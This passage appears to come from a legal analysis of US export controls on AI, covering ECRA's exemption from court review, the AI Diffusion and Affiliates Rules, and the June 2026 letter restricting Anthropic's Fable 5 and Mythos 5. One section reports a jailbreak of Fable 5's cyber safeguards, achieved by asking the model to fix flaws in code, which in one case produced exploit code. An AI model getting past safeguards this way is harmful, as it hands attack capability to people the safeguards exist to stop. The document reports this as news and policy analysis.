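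The Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view a year after *Loper Bright*, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The state and a local landowner challenged a license to store nuclear waste in West Texas. They had not been parties to the licensing proceeding, so they could not seek court review in the usual way. A lower court heard their ultra vires claim anyway and canceled the license, finding that no statute authorized it. The Supreme Court reversed, 6 to 3. It said the challengers "basically dress up a typical statutory-authority argument as an ultra vires claim," and that even if they were right about the statute, their argument would fall well short of the standard for such a claim.

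The Court's second reason was that people in the challengers' position had another path to judicial review. A company fighting an export control often has no such path, so only the first reason would count against it, but that reason is probably enough to defeat its challenge. *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reports that at least two legal experts said the ruling may limit ultra vires review more generally.

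*Loper Bright* may have made the exemption more valuable to BIS. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit said that ultra vires review was even more lenient than *Chevron*, the doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron*, so most agencies now face stricter review, while BIS is still reviewed under the lenient ultra vires standard.

In the sanctions case *Van Loon* (2024), a federal appeals court could apply ordinary review because the sanctions statute has no equivalent of section 4821(a). The court examined dictionaries, precedents and the surrounding text, and held that the Treasury could not block certain cryptocurrency software as foreign "property." Moloney (2025) uses the same method in *BIS Meets Loper Bright* to interpret "national security" in ECRA. Moloney sees *Loper Bright* as a potential threat to BIS but expects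 courts to uphold the agency's broad view of the term.

The extra deference on foreign affairs may survive too. In another sanctions case, the government argued that this deference comes from the separation of powers, not from *Chevron* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). *Is Trade Special?* (Beline, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a parallel in import law, the test for presidential trade decisions, which also fall outside the APA. Apart from constitutional violations, judges intervene only if the president clearly misread the statute, seriously violated a required procedure or acted outside the power Congress gave. Courts developed that test without relying on *Chevron*, so overruling *Chevron* does not directly undermine it.

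### The constitutional claims that remain

Section 4821(a) does not mention the Constitution, and the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak clearly to keep constitutional claims out of court, so an exporter can still argue that BIS denied it due process, for example by punishing it without fair notice or a chance to respond. The mill made a due process claim but did not rely on it in seeking the injunction. FedEx also made one, and the trial court dismissed it because strict liability was a rational way to protect national security. When FedEx complained on appeal that the rule gave carriers too little notice, the D.C. Circuit pointed out that the company had already settled two cases under it.

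These claims are more useful to American companies than to foreign ones, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no constitutional rights. An American developer such as Anthropic, which received an export-control letter from BIS in June 2026, is better placed to bring them and could also invoke the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech. It is much less certain whether that protection extends to a model's weights.

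### Should export controls stay exempt?

Supporters of the exemption can point to secrecy, foreign policy and speed. BIS may base a listing on intelligence that it cannot publish. Its decisions can affect negotiations with other governments, and judges are poorly placed to assess those effects. Buyers can also use advance notice to stockpile, as the chip controls showed.

The need for speed is a good reason to skip public comment before issuing a rule, but a weaker reason to limit lawsuits, because they usually begin after the rule has taken effect and so give buyers no advance warning. The better argument for limiting lawsuits is that judges' mistakes could be irreversible. If a court suspended a chip control for three months and the government then won on appeal, the chips sold in the meantime would already be in China.

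Secrecy is a less persuasive reason for limiting suits, because courts can handle classified evidence. BIS's regulation *Judicial review of agency action* (2020) lets the government show such evidence to a judge privately if a case reaches court. Judges can also defer to the government on foreign policy within ordinary review, and the APA already exempts foreign affairs rules from prior public comment.

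The case against the exemption is strongest for the Entity List, because a listing can cut a named company off from American technology. Moloney objects that BIS often gives thin reasons for its listings. When it listed the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua in 2018, it cited a significant risk of activities that could harm national security, although its main worry was probably the future of American chipmaking. The committee that runs the list also needs a unanimous vote to remove a company but only a majority to add one. Moloney recommends that BIS give factual reasons, cite the part of ECRA it relies on, hire more staff and set realistic deadlines for removal requests, but does not propose ordinary court review.

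In Recommendation 91-2, issued in 1991, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, urged APA procedures and judicial review for export controls, which an earlier statute had exempted. Congress kept the exemption when it passed ECRA in 2018.

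## The AI Diffusion Rule and the Affiliates Rule

The government can easily drop export controls, even though they are hard to defeat in court. In 2025, BIS set aside two far-reaching rules that no court had struck down. The Biden administration had issued the first, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days. The Trump administration issued the second, the Affiliates Rule, and suspended it six weeks later.

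### A worldwide license requirement

The AI Diffusion Rule is the common name for BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Earlier chip controls had applied mainly to China and other countries that worried the US government. The new rule required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and then made exceptions for buyers the government trusted. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) describes three groups of countries. They faced roughly these terms, with computing power converted into Nvidia H100 chips:

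| Destination | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea | No license for buyers headquartered in the group that certified they would follow the rules | No license for companies headquartered in the group, if they stored the weights securely |
| About 120 other countries | License needed above about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, with a national quota of about 50,000 | License needed, unless the recipient was headquartered in the US or an allied country and stored the weights securely |
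| China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries | Effectively barred | Effectively barred |

A company could get around the national quotas by having BIS approve its data centers in advance, which meant accepting security and reporting requirements.

The rule was also the first US export control written for model weights. It gave them their own entry on the control list, 4E091, which covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. A national quota of 50,000 H100s could train such a model in about two months if the chips averaged 40% of their top speed. The entry excluded models with published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published ones. The control would therefore have stopped applying to closed models once open models surpassed them.

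AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, extended the control to weights trained abroad on advanced chips under US export jurisdiction, including some weights that had never been in the United States. BIS also warned cloud companies that if they rented computing power to foreign customers to train such models, and a customer then exported the weights illegally, they might have aided the violation. It told them to ask about export plans first.

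### Issued five days before a change of president

The text of the AI Diffusion Rule became public on January 10, 2025, according to a BIS (2025) briefing announcement. BIS published the rule on January 15, five days before Donald Trump took office. Companies had 120 days to comply with most of it and a year for certain security requirements, according to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025).

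The timing probably explains why BIS used an interim final rule. If it had published a proposal in January, a 60-day comment period would have ended in March, and the new administration could have killed the proposal by doing nothing. The ECRA exemption let the outgoing officials put the rule into the regulations first, so their successors had to act to stop it. Although the rule came late in the administration, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), from the law firm Gibson Dunn, described it as the product of a broad process across several agencies, predicted that its aims would still matter to Trump officials, and advised companies to start preparing.

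Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reported that the public could comment until May 15, which was also the compliance date for most of the requirements. BIS would have had no time to act on comments filed near the deadline before companies had to comply, and the officials who wrote the rule would have left by then.

Industry and allied governments protested. Nvidia complained that the government had drafted the rule in secret and that the rule would hurt American companies without making the country safer. Microsoft warned that countries under the quotas would turn to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected that the rule split its single market, since it exempted only ten of the 27 EU members. Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, had quotas. If the Biden administration had published a draft for comment, it would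 have heard these complaints before issuing the rule, though it might well have gone ahead anyway.

### The press release of May 2025

On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule. It said it would publish a notice of rescission, tell enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime, and issue a replacement "in the future," according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

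In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule but did not rescind it, as people often say it did. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. The Commerce Department encouraged the mistake by heading its press release "Department of Commerce Announces Rescission" and posting two conflicting versions. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that the web page described the rescission as "announced" and the PDF described it as "initiated." The department later told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the regulations.

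On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows security regulations. The government's agenda said the project would repeal parts of the Diffusion Rule and create a simpler framework for selling American AI technology abroad. BIS withdrew the draft fifteen days later, the blog reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

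BIS could legally have removed the rule with a single notice in May 2025. It probably took so long because it had tied the repeal to a replacement and could not decide what the replacement should be.

BIS finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its rule on renting chips abroad. The repeal removed several of the license exceptions and 4E091, the control list's only entry for model weights. But Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept two parts. One is an exception that lets companies send chips and chip technology to private manufacturers and warehouses outside China without a license. The other extends US jurisdiction to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, whatever country they are going to.

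### GAO's opinion on non-enforcement

The law firm Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The 1996 act requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject it through a fast-track procedure. ECRA does not exempt BIS from the act.

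GAO answered on May 12, 2026, that the non-enforcement policy was a rule and that the department should have submitted it. GAO treated the press release as two decisions. The plan to repeal the Diffusion Rule was unfinished, so the department had nothing to submit yet. The order to stop enforcing it was complete, applied to every exporter, and governed future conduct, which is enough to make an agency statement a rule.

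The department argued that the policy was not final, citing the test courts use to decide whether someone can sue over an agency action. GAO replied that this test applies to lawsuits, not to what Congress may review.

The harder question was whether the policy fell under the act's exception for internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. Agencies routinely decide which violations to pursue, and GAO does not treat every such decision as a rule. In 2024 it found that the Education Department's temporary leniency toward people who missed student loan payments was procedural, because the payments were still due and interest kept accruing. But in January 2026 it reached the opposite conclusion about a press statement that the credit union regulator used to end a reporting requirement. GAO thought Commerce's policy on the Diffusion Rule was closer to the credit union case,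 because Commerce was acting as though the exporters' obligations no longer existed. The department had also weakened its argument by predicting that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties."

GAO's reasoning is persuasive, but its opinion had little practical effect. GAO cannot compel an agency to submit a rule, and the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing whether an agency complied with the Act. Warren had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18, which the Senate generally treats as the start of the period for a disapproval vote. But disapproval needs the president's signature or two-thirds of each house, so Congress could hardly have restored enforcement against Trump's wishes. The policy continued until BIS repealed the rule.

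An outsider who wanted the rule enforced would have fared no better in court. ECRA rules out an ordinary APA suit, and even under the APA, courts have presumed since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

### A year of doubt about Chinese subsidiaries

Exporters meanwhile had to work out which parts of the regulations BIS still enforced. From November 17, 2023, an American company needed a license to sell H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company, because BIS had extended the chip controls to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they were located. Crowell & Moring (2026) explain that the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the section that contained the new worldwide requirement. When BIS then stopped enforcing what the Diffusion Rule had added, it was unclear whether the older requirement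 had lapsed too.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that BIS "received questions" on this point. BIS answered them on May 31, 2026, more than a year after the press release and 19 days after GAO's opinion. It said that the license requirement for the subsidiary had never lapsed, and that the only controls it was not enforcing were the worldwide ones on sales that involved no such company. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) likewise attributes the guidance to questions from industry.

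A cautious exporter would have kept applying for licenses, since nothing in the announcement suggested that the administration wanted to make sales to Chinese companies easier. But a seller who assumed that no license was needed could have shipped chips illegally for a year. Civil penalties under ECRA do not depend on intent, as FedEx's case had shown, and Crowell & Moring advised companies with possible past violations to consider reporting themselves. The guidance did let legitimate data-center operators keep using chips they already had, until further notice.

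A formal repeal in May 2025 would have prevented most of this confusion. An agency repealing a rule has to identify which text it is deleting and which it is keeping, so BIS would have had to decide then where the 2023 requirement belonged. By issuing a press release instead, BIS postponed that decision and left exporters to guess.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Entity List used to restrict only the companies BIS had named, so a listed company could keep buying American technology through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS had to find such subsidiaries and add them one by one. It listed Inspur Group, a Chinese maker of AI servers, in March 2023, but took another two years to list six of Inspur's subsidiaries.

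The Affiliates Rule of September 30, 2025, automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). The test adds up the stakes of different owners and applies through chains of ownership. If one listed company owns 30% of a chip distributor and another owns 25%, the distributor is restricted. If that distributor owns 60% of a data center, the data center is restricted too.

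BIS also issued this rule as an interim final rule under the ECRA exemption. On October 30, Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea. The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The suspension took effect on November 10, 41 days after BIS published the rule.

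BIS did not mention China or the deal in the suspension notice. It estimated that exporters would file 245 fewer license applications over the year, a small saving. Exporters probably benefited more from no longer having to trace the owners of every foreign customer.

The notice set the rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026. Four days before the suspension expired, BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule on hold until January 10, 2027, and gives no reason. In both notices, BIS wrote that it had not considered the public comments on the Affiliates Rule and would do so in a later rulemaking, so commenters have had no answer more than a year after the rule appeared.

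### Easy to make, easy to drop

The government would have had a harder time dropping either rule under the ordinary APA process. An agency that wants to repeal a rule normally has to propose the repeal, take comments and defend its reasons in court. The *State Farm* airbag case was about such a repeal. Agencies cannot simply suspend ordinary rules either. In *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (2017), the D.C. Circuit threw out the Environmental Protection Agency's 90-day stay of a rule on methane leaks from oil and gas sites, reasoning that delaying a rule amounts to amending or revoking it. BIS did not have to meet any such requirement when it suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year.

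The exemption therefore protects the government from lawsuits when it drops a rule as well as when it issues one. People who want to keep a control are as powerless in court as people who want to remove it. The government can drop a rule without process if it made the rule that way, and for both of these rules that mattered more than any weakness a judge might have found.

Ordinary procedure might not have saved the Diffusion Rule, though. The Biden administration would have had to propose it at least a year earlier. A new Congress can also use the Congressional Review Act to overturn rules that an outgoing administration finishes in its last months, so comments and a careful record protect a rule only if the agency starts early enough.

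A rule that is easy to reverse can also be useful, particularly when the technology is changing quickly. For example, DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly one-thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. On the day Trump took office, the company released R1, a model built on V3 that rivaled OpenAI's leading reasoning model on several tests. R1's weights were public, so 4E091 would not have applied to it anyway, but its success suggested that computing power was a poorer guide to capability than BIS had assumed. If BIS had needed two years to revise the threshold, companies might have spent most of that time complying with a limit that no longer made sense. A government that can easily correct its mistakes may also be more willing to act before it is sure of the facts.

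This is a good argument for letting BIS amend its rules quickly, but it does not fit the Diffusion Rule. BIS could have replaced the threshold or the quotas within days, but it left the whole text in place, unenforced, for 18 months. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule more clearly, stating which provisions were on hold and until when, but exporters still learned only days before the deadline that they would not need to resume ownership checks in November. They must now decide whether to prepare for January 11, when the rule will return unless BIS suspends it again.

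## The June 2026 export-control letter to Anthropic

When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the United States no longer had a working export control for AI models. A year later, the Commerce Department restricted two models without issuing a rule. In a letter on June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models. He withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before a court had ruled on it.

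### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release with safeguards that block many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and heard no objection.

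On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to Axios' source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

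Lutnick required a license to export either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located," according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement also covered many of Anthropic's engineers in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for all users, including Americans.

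The government lifted the controls in two steps. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees, but he did not mention Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted his June 30 announcement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn." Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

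### Two accounts of the flaw

The administration's fullest account came from David Sacks, its former AI czar, in a post covered by *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Sacks said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around the guardrails that separated Fable 5 from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" turned to export controls after he refused.

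Tom's Hardware also relayed a report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. On June 30 the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail missing from the first statement. Anthropic said every other model it tested could do the same, including its older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

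Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

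Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, and Fable 5 was still online when the letter arrived. The dispute is over whether the bypass gave users any capability that only Mythos had. Anthropic named the models it had compared, so others can check its claim, and the government has published no evidence against it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, though she had received the report from Anthropic. Anthropic's account of the flaw is the more convincing. But that Friday officials did not have the results of two weeks of testing, and the evidence does not settle Sacks's other complaint, that Anthropic should have paused the model while it investigated.

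### How BIS uses is-informed letters

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a named company that it needs a license for a specified export. The requirement takes effect without a public comment period, and the government does not publish the letter. BIS has used such letters fairly often for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). They usually concern particular buyers that may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. Broader public restrictions often follow, as they did after the August 2022 letter to Nvidia.

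Unlike the chip letters, which restricted goods that crossed a border, Lutnick's letter applied to an online service and to every foreigner in the world. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter before it went out, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but Kessler said they do not have to sign off on is-informed letters. He said the Commerce Department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

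Six days after the letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for its legal basis and the evidence behind it. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the Commerce Department had tested them against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

### The two authorities Lutnick cited

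Lutnick relied on a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, and a section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The regulation lets BIS impose a license requirement by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws would interest those services, and Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives that concern a factual basis. Requiring a license for a programmer in Toronto is harder to justify. The government could argue that a user anywhere might pass access on to China, but Mayer Brown knows of no earlier worldwide requirement based on this kind of risk.

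Section 4817 deals with emerging and foundational technologies. In the text printed by FindLaw, it sets out a sequence:

1. The president establishes and leads a process among several agencies to identify technologies that are essential to national security and not already covered by certain other controls.
2. The agencies draw on public and classified information. They consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would work.
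3. The process must "include a notice and comment period."
4. The Commerce Secretary sets controls on "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)," the subsection that creates this process. The Secretary must take into account which countries face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology for what.
5. The Secretary may use "interim controls," for example by telling a company that it needs an export license.

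Congress therefore plainly allowed is-informed letters for emerging technologies. But under the statute, they are a way to control a technology that the agencies have already identified, with public comment at some point in the process. ECRA's exemption from the APA does not remove the comment requirement, because ECRA itself imposes it. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls*, Congress wrote the section as an alternative to a wider review of American investments abroad, and chose an ongoing interagency process with public notice and comment.

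One of the government's two possible answers is that the public has already had a chance to comment. In 2018 the department asked for comments on emerging technologies and listed artificial intelligence among the categories it was considering, and in 2020 BIS asked a similar question about foundational technologies. But the 2018 notice proposed no controls, and asking about AI in general is very different from identifying two models, or models with a particular ability, as essential to national security.

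The other answer is that an interim control would be of little use in an emergency if it had to wait for public comment. This makes sense as policy, but it does not fit the statute's wording well. Kessler's testimony that is-informed letters need no interagency review adds to the difficulty. He may be right about such letters in general, but section 4817 covers only technologies identified through an interagency process.

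### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable 5 is a hosted model: it runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. A user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back. To require a license for this access, the government has to show that the user receives something export law covers.

Export controls can apply even when the user is in the United States. Under BIS's regulations, a company that releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the US makes a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, an engineer who shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in California has exported them to China. Showing the designs counts as a "release," and the main legal dispute is over whether Anthropic releases anything when it answers a prompt.

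In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that the letter had a plausible legal framework behind it, but that the framework's strength depends on whether the government means to control a model's weights, its outputs or any use of it.

The weights are the easiest case, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company would need to fix a security flaw. Lutnick did not rely on 4E091, the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced entry for weights.

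Lutnick named the models themselves as the controlled items, which Mayer Brown says the Commerce Department had never done before. The law defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using another item, but he did not identify that item.

**Outputs.** A model's answers can also be technology. If Fable 5 explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation might count, and the user would certainly have received it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues this in detail. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about military equipment, without jailbreaks. Each model gave information that would probably fall under the State Department's arms-export rules in at least one category, although the testers did not build anything to check its accuracy.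 The article concludes that the developer is the exporter because the developer decides who can use the model and with what safeguards.

The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this theory does not match Lutnick's letter. Lutnick restricted two whole models rather than certain kinds of answers, and most of the answers those models would give did not exist yet. The theory would support a narrower order, such as a license requirement for giving foreign users working attack code. Rozenshtein thinks a total ban could be justified only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers. That would make the disagreement over the jailbreak a legal question as well as a technical one.

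The letter covered any use of the models, even when the answer was harmless, so the government probably needs to show that access is itself an export. BIS had long said in advisory opinions that access to cloud services is not an export. The same opinions left chip rental uncontrolled, and Mayer Brown found them still on the BIS website. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5 users never see the model's weights, source code or design.

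The government's best reply is that access to a model allows distillation, in which someone trains another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, giving someone access starts to look like slowly transferring the model itself.

The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse-engineering object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can, with much work, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstruction does not amount to a release of source code, the possibility of distillation should not amount to a release either. This is a good argument for a foreign engineer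 in California but less helpful for a user in Toronto, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports, and a company that sends object code abroad can still be exporting software.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic might qualify for an exception for software that is already widely available. This argument seems weaker, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 but nobody outside the company and its partners had a copy. Anthropic could hardly argue both that giving people access does not release the model and that this access had already distributed it.

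The better reading of the regulations seems to be that access is not an export. The November 2026 rule on renting chips avoided this problem by regulating shipments, but nothing is shipped when a foreign customer uses an American model on an American server.

### Would a court have struck the letter down?

Under ordinary APA review, the letter would have been in serious trouble. Lutnick gave no reasons, and a judge would have decided independently what counts as an export. But ECRA leaves a challenger only the ultra vires test, which requires a plain violation of a clear command in the statute. Four arguments were available:

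| Argument | Text it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Using a hosted model is not an export | ECRA covers exports and does not mention remote access | No provision clearly forbids the government's reading |
| The military-intelligence rule covers only certain countries | 15 C.F.R. 744.22 | It is a regulation, and the D.C. Circuit doubts that breaching one is enough |
| Models or their answers are informational materials | Section 4817 says the Secretary "may not control" them | Whether AI models or answers qualify is unsettled |
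| No process with public comment had identified the models | Section 4817 requires one | Lutnick also cited a second authority |

The argument about access drew the most attention from lawyers, but it would probably fail for the same reason that Changji Esquel's did.

The argument about informational materials has much stronger support in the statutory text. Section 4817 forbids controls under its emerging-technology power on anything described in section 1702(b), part of the main sanctions statute. Section 1702(b) exempts things like publications and films from sanctions to protect the free exchange of information. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this protection as a limit on sanctions that the export regulations lack, but Congress wrote it into section 4817 too. The prohibition is clear enough, but a judge would have to decide whether it covers an AI system that writes new text and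 code on request. That question is so uncertain that it is difficult to call a violation plain.

The strongest argument is therefore that Lutnick apparently controlled these models before any process with a comment period had identified them. A judge could rule on that without deciding what an AI model is or what "release" means. The government could still say that the statute requires a comment period for the process as a whole and not for each technology, which may be enough to make the violation less than plain.

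Even a win on this point might not have ended the license requirement. The government would have fallen back on the military-intelligence regulation and on ECRA's catch-all power, which saved Changji Esquel's listing. The letter would probably have survived, at least for users in the countries that the regulation names. Its worldwide scope was most at risk because it depended more heavily on section 4817.

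### Legion LegalTech sues

Anthropic did not sue. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply chain risk, and it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Daily talks with the Commerce Department also offered a quicker way to get the models back than a lawsuit, which would have had to meet a very demanding legal test.

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government instead, filing in federal court in Washington on June 23, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The San Jose, California, company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, arguing that it could not recover the ground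 it lost to competitors while the models were offline.

Legion LegalTech asked the court to vacate the directive and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the main sanctions statute and had violated the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). ECRA's exemption from the APA would have been a direct obstacle to the APA claim.

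A week after Legion filed, Lutnick withdrew the controls. The government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, so it had not yet had to defend the letter. Legion dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process."

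### Mootness

Federal courts can decide only live disputes, so a case becomes moot when a court can no longer do anything useful for whoever brought it. Legion had asked a judge to cancel an order and stop officials from enforcing it, but after June 30 there was no order to cancel or enforce. A claim for money can keep a case alive after an order ends, but the federal government is generally immune from claims for lost business unless Congress has allowed them.

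Legion might have used two exceptions. One stops a defendant from escaping judgment by ending its conduct while remaining free to resume it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government removed an American from the No Fly List after he sued. The Supreme Court let the case continue because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on the list for the same reasons. Lutnick's reservations would have helped Legion here. In his June 26 letter, he kept the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements," as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and he later warned that the requirement could return.

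The other exception covers disputes that always end too quickly for a court to decide. The Supreme Court has treated two years as short enough, and the letter was in effect for 18 days. The challenger must also show a reasonable expectation that the same thing will happen to it again. Legion would have had to persuade a judge that the government was likely to cut off another model Legion used, which would have been harder for a customer than for Anthropic.

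The withdrawal removed most of Legion's reasons to continue the case, though it did not necessarily make the case moot. The company had its model back and could no longer show the urgent harm it needed for an injunction. If it had continued, it would have been paying lawyers to establish a principle under a test that challengers rarely meet.

The government can therefore impose a short order, get what it wants from a company and withdraw the order before a judge examines it. An 18-day shutdown was long enough to obtain commitments from Anthropic and to show other developers what could happen to them. An administration official told Axios on June 13 that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary review process in President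 Trump's June executive order. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models," S&P Global reported.

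## Voluntary government review of frontier models before release

The review process that Bera asked about comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Anthropic letter. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already had agreements to examine major OpenAI and Anthropic models before and after release. On May 5 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The same day, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

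### What the order asks of developers

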